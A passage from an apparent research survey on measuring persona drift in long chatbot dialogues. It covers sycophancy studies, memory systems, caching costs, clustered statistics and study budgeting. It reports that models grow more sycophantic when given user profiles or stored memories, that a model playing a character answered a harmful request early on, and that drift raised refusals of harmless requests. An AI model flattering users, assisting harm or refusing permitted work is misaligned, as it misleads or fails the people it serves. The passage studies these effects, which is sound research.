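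The partner was a script of 102 messages, in one of two versions. GPT-4o wrote the first, an interview with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The second consists of real people's messages to chatbots from the PRISM collection, such as "Could I have a recipe for shortbread?" Nearly all the messages make sense after any reply, so the script avoids most of the mismatches that fixed turns can cause. It also prevents a feedback loop with a second model, a problem that *Persistent Personas?* criticises in earlier drift studies. But the second version has no consistent user, since its messages come from unrelated conversations and switch between topics such as squirrels and horror films.

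Each model wrote all its own replies and produced 36 dialogues, one for each combination of nine conditions (the eight characters and the default), two scripts and two message orders. The researchers then took ten evenly spaced prefixes from every dialogue, ranging in length from no rounds to all 102, and added standard test items after each one. The items included personality questions, questions about the character's life, general instructions, harmful requests, and requests that only sounded harmful, such as "How do I kill a python script?"

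| Measure | Over the interview | Over the everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the character | Decline | Decline more |
| Personality | Moves towards the default | Moves further towards the default |
| Answers about the character's life and expertise | Get worse | Get worse |
| Answers to general instructions | Improve to the default level | Improve, then get worse |
| Obeying exact constraints, such as "use four conjunctions" | No clear trend | Some decline, mostly not significant |
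| Refusing harmful requests | Increases | Increases |
| Refusing harmless requests | Increases | No increase |

As the models drifted out of character, their answers became more like the default model's. The researchers used a program to find word patterns that distinguish a character's answers from the default model's, such as Gaston's "Magnificent". After the full dialogues, it found 41% fewer of these patterns.

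Losing the character made the models safer in one respect. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to hurt someone as much as possible, but after 102 interview rounds it refused. A drop in a persona score can therefore benefit the public, although it would still be a failure if a tutor meant to ask questions started giving away the answers.

*Persistent Personas?* suggests that the growing conversation dilutes the description of the character. That can't be the whole explanation, because everyday requests weakened the character more than the interview did, even when the researchers compared dialogues with equal amounts of text. Ordinary requests probably get ordinary answers, which then stay in the history as examples. A simple experiment could separate the two causes. Since the messages don't depend on earlier replies, researchers could have a fresh copy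 of the model answer each one in character, then join the answers into a history of 102 rounds. If the model stays in character after this history, its own earlier lapses were the main problem. If it still drifts, dilution becomes more likely.

The general pattern is fairly convincing because several measures show it, but some details rest on weak evidence. Each model had only two dialogues per character and script, and running hundreds of test items after the same dialogue doesn't make up for that. A judge model scored most of the tests. Its scores matched one researcher's almost perfectly on refusals, but barely more than chance on general instructions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12). Larger models lost less of their character, though even the largest lost some, and all seven models tested are now old.

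No dialogue in the study exceeded the model's context window. Each model's longest dialogue had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the windows held at least 131,000. Comparing models at the same round can mean comparing quite different amounts of text. With the same 102 user messages, the longest dialogue had 60,000 tokens for Nemotron 8B and 110,000 for Qwen 3 4B. If Qwen's dialogue grew evenly, it passed 60,000 tokens around round 56.

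### Memories from earlier sessions

A stored memory can influence a model from its first reply. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) points out that most chatbots condense a user's past conversations into a profile, so a test with one long history may not resemble real use. In its experiments, models tended to agree more when they had any context about the user. They took on the user's point of view only when the context revealed that view.

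*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests how a user profile, a conversation that reveals the user's persona, and length alone affect how often 14 models agree inappropriately. Adding a profile to a fresh chat raised the rate in every model, by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points. A conversation that revealed the user's persona raised it in 13 models, by up to 10.5 points compared with a conversation about science and technology. But 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal content lowered it by 1.45 points on average. The researchers tested only this length, so a much longer conversation might have a different effect.

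The models also differed in whether the profile or the conversation influenced them more. Suppose a profile adds 15 points to model X's rate and a conversation adds 1, while the reverse is true for model Y. X would look steadier in a long test with memory switched off, but returning users would find Y steadier.

Memory systems don't all store the same things. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), users expressed a mistaken view in an earlier conversation, and the assistant either supported them or disagreed. With the memory system Zep, later answers to moral questions were sycophantic in 24.8% of cases if the assistant had supported the user and 15.7% if it had disagreed. With Mem0, the rates were 43.7% and 42.1%. The researchers infer that Zep's memories retain the assistant's stance as well as the user's claims. If so, such a system might also carry a changed persona into a new session, for example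 through a note that the chatbot and the visitor had enjoyed joking about pharaohs.

This can spoil the comparison that many drift studies depend on. Suppose the museum's chatbot scores 0.9 for formality in a fresh chat and 0.5 after 180 rounds. If the researchers open the "fresh" chat in the same account and stored notes lower its score to 0.6, they will measure a fall of 0.1 instead of 0.4. For the baseline, they need an account with an empty memory. A second baseline with the stored notes would show how much of the change persists between sessions.

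Existing memory tests mostly check facts. *MemGym* (2026) lists four dialogue tests of between 9,000 and 380,000 tokens, all with conversations fixed in advance. In *AMemGym* (2026), the assistant talks with a simulated user whose circumstances change over time, and the correct answers to the user's questions change too. The assistant can learn more about the user by asking good questions, which a fixed log doesn't allow.

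An assistant could pass a test of facts after losing its character, for instance by remembering the stairs but answering in slang. It could also misuse an accurate memory. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as letting a user's stored beliefs or attributes sway an answer that should be independent of them. Researchers who adapt these tests to measure persona should score the manner of each answer separately from its facts.

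### Reporting what the model read

A claim that a model stayed in character for 200 rounds is hard to interpret without a record of its context. For the museum dialogue with summaries, the record could look like this:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Total length | 200 rounds, 201,000 tokens |
| Context window | 100,000 tokens |
| Most text read before any reply | About 89,000 tokens |
| Rule for cutting | Summary at 90,000 tokens, in rounds 90 and 178 |
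| System prompt | Sent in full with every request |
| Summariser | The tested model, with the prompt published |
| Memory | Off, with a new account for each dialogue |
| Partner's context | The full dialogue, under the same headings |

Researchers should use the program's records, not the advertised context window, to determine how much text the model received. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the automatic truncation setting cut conversations at about 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would be easy to check from token counts. Anthropic's interface, for example, reports the tokens used by every request, and a sudden drop in that number between two rounds would show that text had been cut.

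If the researchers have kept the full history, they can also measure how much the rule for shortening it matters. They take one dialogue at round 180, rebuild the chatbot's context in several ways and ask the same probe each time. Suppose the chatbot's formality is 0.55 with the full text, 0.70 with only the system prompt and the last two rounds, and 0.80 when the summary is added to those two rounds. Removing the old text then raises formality by 0.15, and adding the summary raises it by another 0.10. The researchers need several answers for each context and should repeat the comparison on several dialogues, because a single summary may happen to be unusually formal.

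## What long dialogues cost and how to sample them

A language model reads the whole conversation again before each reply, so the cost of a dialogue grows faster than its length. Suppose every message has $m$ tokens, each side has a system prompt of $s$ tokens, and the partner writes first. Before its reply in round $i$, the tested model reads its system prompt, $i$ partner messages and $i-1$ replies of its own. The first $N$ odd numbers add up to $N^2$, so over $N$ rounds it reads

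$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(s+(2i-1)m\big) = Ns + mN^2$$

tokens. The partner reads one message fewer in each round, which makes $Ns + mN(N-1)$. With $m = 300$ and $s = 500$, this gives:

| Rounds | Tokens in the finished dialogue | Tested model reads | Partner reads | Each side writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9,000 | 75,000 | 70,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 3.05 million | 3.02 million | 30,000 |

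The second dialogue is about seven times as long as the first, but the tested model reads about 40 times as much. Chatbots usually write longer messages than users do. If each of the partner's messages has $u$ tokens and each reply has $v$, the tested model reads $Ns + uN(N+1)/2 + vN(N-1)/2$ tokens. The museum chatbot from the previous section, with a 1,000-token system prompt, 100-token questions and 900-token replies, would read about 5.1 million tokens in 100 rounds.

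### What caching saves

Providers can store the results of processing a text and reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same text, which is called *prefix caching*. After round 1, the only new text in each round is the tested model's last reply and the partner's next message. Providers therefore process only $s + (2N-1)m$ new tokens, which is 60,200 for 100 rounds. The other 2.99 million come from the cache.

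Cached tokens are cheap but not free. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input without caching | Writing to the cache for 5 minutes | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | \$0.10 | \$0.125 | \$0.01 | \$0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | \$2 | \$2.50 | \$0.10 | \$10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$4 | \$5 | \$0.20 | \$20 |

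At Sonnet's prices, the tested model's side of a 100-round dialogue costs \$6.40 without caching and \$0.75 with it. The total number of tokens read from the cache still grows with the square of the number of rounds. At 100 rounds, reading the cache costs about as much as writing the replies, but at 500 rounds it would make up about three quarters of a \$9.75 bill. For researchers who run a model on their own hardware, the computation per token also grows, because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

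Haiku's prices in the table apply only to requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Longer requests cost five times as much per token, and cached tokens count towards the limit. In the example, the higher prices begin in round 167.

Caching also has practical limits. If a program summarises or drops the old part of a conversation, the provider must reprocess everything after the change. The five-minute cache expires if a live participant takes six minutes to answer. Anthropic offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs twice the normal input price. Anthropic also halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait. This discount suits probes on saved prefixes, but a dialogue is poorly suited to batching because each message has to wait for the one before.

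Dollar costs go out of date quickly. The early-October version of Anthropic's *Pricing* listed the newest Haiku model at \$1 per million input tokens, ten times the price of its successor six weeks later. Researchers should therefore publish token counts as well.

### Probes and published budgets

When researchers ask test questions in separate copies (forks) of a dialogue, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions, the model rereads the dialogue up to that point for every question. Asking one question after each round roughly doubles the number of tokens the tested model reads. Asking five questions after every tenth round of the 100-round dialogue adds about 1.7 million tokens, which cost \$3.35 without caching or \$0.17 from the cache, excluding the cost of the answers.

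Because of their budget, Ko and Geiping ran Claude 4.5 Opus for only 10 turns, and only with a copy of itself, while the other models ran for 20. Halving the length cuts the text the model has to read to about a quarter. But their comparison of self-chat endpoints therefore compares Opus's tenth turn with the other models' twentieth, and Opus may not have finished changing by turn 10.

Gholami and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B as their simulated user partly for its serving cost, and they call three of the OpenAI models they tested a "practical cost tier". In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, most of the computing cost came from simulating the user and judging the conversation, and the researchers chose their judge model partly to reduce it. The research question usually fixes the tested model, so the partner is a natural place to save money. But a cheaper partner can change the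 result, so researchers should run at least some dialogues with a more expensive one.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) estimates that a thorough run of a customer-service test would cost \$556 with Claude Opus, counting only the tokens that the agent writes. Leaving out input tokens is tolerable for short conversations, but input makes up 95% of the cost in the 100-round example without caching.

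### Why 1,500 replies can count as 188

One hundred dialogues of 15 rounds contain 1,500 replies to score. The replies in a dialogue share a history, however, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a score and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores from the same dialogue. With $n$ dialogues of $T$ scores each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nT}\,\big(1+(T-1)\rho\big).$$

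The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys and which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. Dividing the number of scores by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,500 replies are equivalent to $1{,}500/8 \approx 188$ independent ones. Extending every dialogue to 100 rounds would raise this only to 198, and it could not exceed $n/\rho = 200$ however long the dialogues were. Adding another 100 dialogues of 15 rounds would double it to 375. Researchers should therefore treat the number of dialogues, not the number of replies, as their sample size.

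This calculation is for an average over all rounds. Drift studies often estimate the change between an early and a late round instead, and the correlation makes that estimate more precise. The variance of the average change is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, because whatever makes a whole dialogue score high or low cancels out. With $\rho = 0.5$, measuring both rounds in the same 100 dialogues is as precise as measuring each round in a separate group of 200.

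Results from Gholami and colleagues give a rough estimate of $\rho$ for task success. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69.6% of individual requests. If requests succeeded independently, it would have completed all three requests in about 34% of dialogues, but it did so in 39.8%. Under the beta-binomial, a common model for correlated successes, this corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.15. Persona scores could easily be more correlated, because early lapses stay in the history. A pilot study can measure their correlation.

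Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that needs no separate estimate of $\rho$. In slightly simplified form, with $y_{dt}$ as the score in round $t$ of dialogue $d$ and $\bar{y}$ as the overall average, it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{nT}\sqrt{\sum_{d}\Big(\sum_{t}(y_{dt}-\bar{y})\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up a dialogue's deviations from the average before the total is squared. Deviations in the same direction produce a large total, while unrelated ones mostly cancel. Miller applied the method to a reading test with several questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For dialogues of equal length, researchers can get practically the same result by averaging each dialogue first and treating the averages as their data. They can also use *evalci* (2026), a software library that repeatedly draws whole clusters at random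 and measures how much the result varies.

These methods need a fair number of dialogues. According to *GYROval*, the usual minimum is about 50 clusters, and with only 11 to 20, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8 to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard intervals fail on small clustered tests, and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

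Dialogues can form clusters when they share a persona. In the Assistant Axis experiment, each pair of models had 100 dialogues per domain, but they came from only five personas. For a claim about therapy clients in general, the effective sample size is closer to five than to 100.

### Scenarios, partners and repeats

With a fixed number of dialogues, researchers can use many scenarios once or a few scenarios many times. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the variance for $S$ tasks with $R$ runs each as

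$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SR},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. If the total $SR$ is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and only more tasks can reduce the first. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

That example assumes tasks account for about 83% of the variance, which is more than Mustahsan and colleagues found in any of their tests (30 to 77%). The advice still holds, since even at 30% the standard error would be 61% lower. But they also give a simpler formula that treats all $SR$ runs as independent, and researchers who repeat scenarios shouldn't use it.

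New scenarios take work to write and check. If a scenario costs $c_s$ and a dialogue $c_d$, the best number of repeats is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_d}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

With \$5 for a scenario, \$0.75 for a dialogue and equal variances, $R^*$ is 2.6, so two or three repeats are enough.

Differences between partners add a further term to the variance, $\sigma_P^2/P$ for $P$ partners. If the fall in a persona score varies between partners with a standard deviation of 0.05, a study that uses two partners to estimate the average fall across partners in general has a standard error of at least 0.035, even with a million dialogues.

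Comparisons between tested models are easier, because researchers can give both models the same scenarios and partners and analyse the differences. Any effect that a scenario has on both models then cancels out. Miller recommends this for all model comparisons and calls the gain free. If two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

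Some subjects also need more dialogues than others. *WEIR* (2026), a method for training agents, distributes its runs by Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling that makes each group's share proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. If persona scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 in therapy-like talks and 0.1 in coding, and both count equally, 90 of 120 dialogues should go to therapy-like talks and 30 to coding. This lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.020 with an equal split to 0.018.

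### Branching from one prefix

A cheaper way to get more late rounds is to save a dialogue partway through and continue it several times. At Sonnet's prices with caching, running rounds 81 to 100 again costs about \$0.20 for the tested model, so four extra endings cost roughly as much as one new 100-round dialogue.

Whether to generate several endings per dialogue or run more complete dialogues depends on $\rho_{80}$, the share of the variance at round 100 that is already determined by the first 80 rounds. Five endings per dialogue give a variance of $\sigma^2\big(\rho_{80} + (1-\rho_{80})/5\big)/n$, and twice as many complete dialogues give $\sigma^2/(2n)$. The two are equal at $\rho_{80} = 0.375$, and new dialogues are better when $\rho_{80}$ is higher. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) warns that continuations from one starting point are often correlated in practice beyond what the starting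 point explains, which reduces the value of each extra branch.

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) seems to recommend the opposite, arguing that several continuations per prefix can do more than additional complete runs. But that work is about training, where the aim is to find out how good one particular prefix is, and more continuations do show that. A drift researcher should branch heavily at a specific lapse to find out whether the model recovers from it, but start new dialogues to find out how often lapses happen.

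Nakash and colleagues propose DIVERT, a method that uses branching to find failures. It runs complete conversations and saves the state before each user message. A language model then picks the user message whose replacement would most change the agent's behaviour, and writes three alternatives. The program takes the alternative least similar to the original and continues from there. On airline tasks, the agent wrote 20% fewer tokens per conversation than in complete runs. The shared beginnings made up 35 to 58% of the text, compared with about 0.5% for independent runs. Caching could therefore save more, but Nakash and colleagues did not measure this.

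With 12 conversations per task, DIVERT found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 13.6 for complete runs, and it exposed a failure in 81 tasks instead of 78. The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common failures are, because it targets sensitive moments and unusual replies. A drift study could use such branches to see how bad a lapse can get, but should leave them out of its average curve.

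### Where to measure and when to stop

Late probes require the model to read more tokens than early ones because the prefix is longer. Several studies in earlier sections also found most of the change at early positions. Probing before the dialogue and after rounds 1, 5, 20, 50 and 100 requires the model to read 108,600 tokens per question, about a third as many as probing after every tenth round. Probing at only two positions would be enough to estimate the total fall, but not to distinguish a sudden change in round 2 from a steady decline.

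Researchers might also want to stop a study as soon as the result looks clear. If they test for a difference after each fifth of the data and stop at the first $p < 0.05$, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. Requiring $p < 0.016$ at each of the five checks keeps it at 5%.

Stopping individual dialogues early saves money, but the later rounds then contain only the harder cases. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), as in the snowball experiments by Laban and colleagues, a conversation ends once the model gives a correct answer. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) describes a similar rule, which ends a dialogue when the assistant has dealt with everything the user wanted, but not before half the maximum length.

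For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 easy problems in every round, and a 10% chance of solving each of 40 hard ones. In round 1, it solves 34% of them. By round 5, about four easy problems and 26 hard ones remain unsolved, and it solves 15% of those. A graph of success by round would show a steep decline, although the model never became worse at any problem.

This *survivor bias* can also hide drift. Suppose that 50 of 100 dialogues always score 0.9 for persona, while the other 50 have fallen to 0.5 by round 10. If 40 users in the second group then leave, the average rises from 0.70 in round 10 to 0.83 in round 20, as if the model had recovered.

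Keeping every simulated user until the last round avoids the problem but makes some conversations unnatural. If users must be free to leave, researchers can give extra weight to the dialogues that continue. In the example, only one in five low-scoring dialogues continued, so each one that did counts five times, and the average returns to 0.70. This works only if researchers can explain who left from the recorded scores, and if some dialogues of each kind continue.

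The unweighted 0.83 is still right for some purposes, since it describes what users who stayed until round 20 encountered. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) analyses first whether an agent's run succeeds, then how well it scores if it does. A drift study could likewise report the share of dialogues that reach each round alongside the average score of those that do.

### A plan for \$1,000

Suppose researchers have \$1,000 to find out which of two models keeps an instructed persona better over 100 rounds. Both models cost as much as Sonnet 5.5. One simulated partner costs as much as Haiku 5.5 and the other as much as Sonnet 5.5, and every message is 300 tokens long.

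With caching, the tested model costs \$0.75 per dialogue and the partner \$0.40 on average. Five probe questions at the six positions above, with answers of 150 tokens, add \$0.10. Another \$0.10 should pay for a judge that scores the answers and checks whether the partner is still acting as a user. The total is \$1.35 per dialogue. Each scenario costs \$5 to write and check, and each tested model goes through it once with each partner.

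| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pilot: 9 scenarios, 36 dialogues | \$94 |
| 75 new scenarios | \$375 |
| 300 main dialogues | \$405 |
| A second run of 10 scenarios, 40 dialogues | \$54 |
| Reserve for failed runs and longer messages | \$72 |

Before the main run, the researchers choose the fall in the persona score between the fresh chat and round 100 as their main measure. For each scenario, they average this fall over the two partners and subtract one model's result from the other's. This gives 75 differences, one per scenario, which they can analyse as independent observations.

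If the fall in a single dialogue has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the four dialogues of a scenario are unrelated, the difference between the models in each scenario also has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average difference over 75 scenarios then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{75} = 0.023$. A difference between the models must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.065, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Without caching, a dialogue would cost about \$11, and the \$780 for the main run would pay for only 16 scenarios. The smallest difference that could be reliably detected would then be 0.14.

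The pilot shows whether these assumptions hold. If the replies are 600 tokens long, the researchers need to reduce the number of scenarios before they start. The second run of ten scenarios shows how much the results vary by chance, which the researchers need to know before claiming that a model does badly with one partner. They should report the two partners separately, because two are too few to represent partners in general. The budget includes no human participants. Paying them for even 25 dialogues of 50 rounds would take up most of it.

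Shortening the dialogues to 50 rounds would reduce the cost of each to about \$0.60. But because writing scenarios takes up so much of the budget, the savings would pay for only about 30 more, which would lower the standard error by 15%. This is a poor tradeoff for researchers who want to know what happens at round 100.
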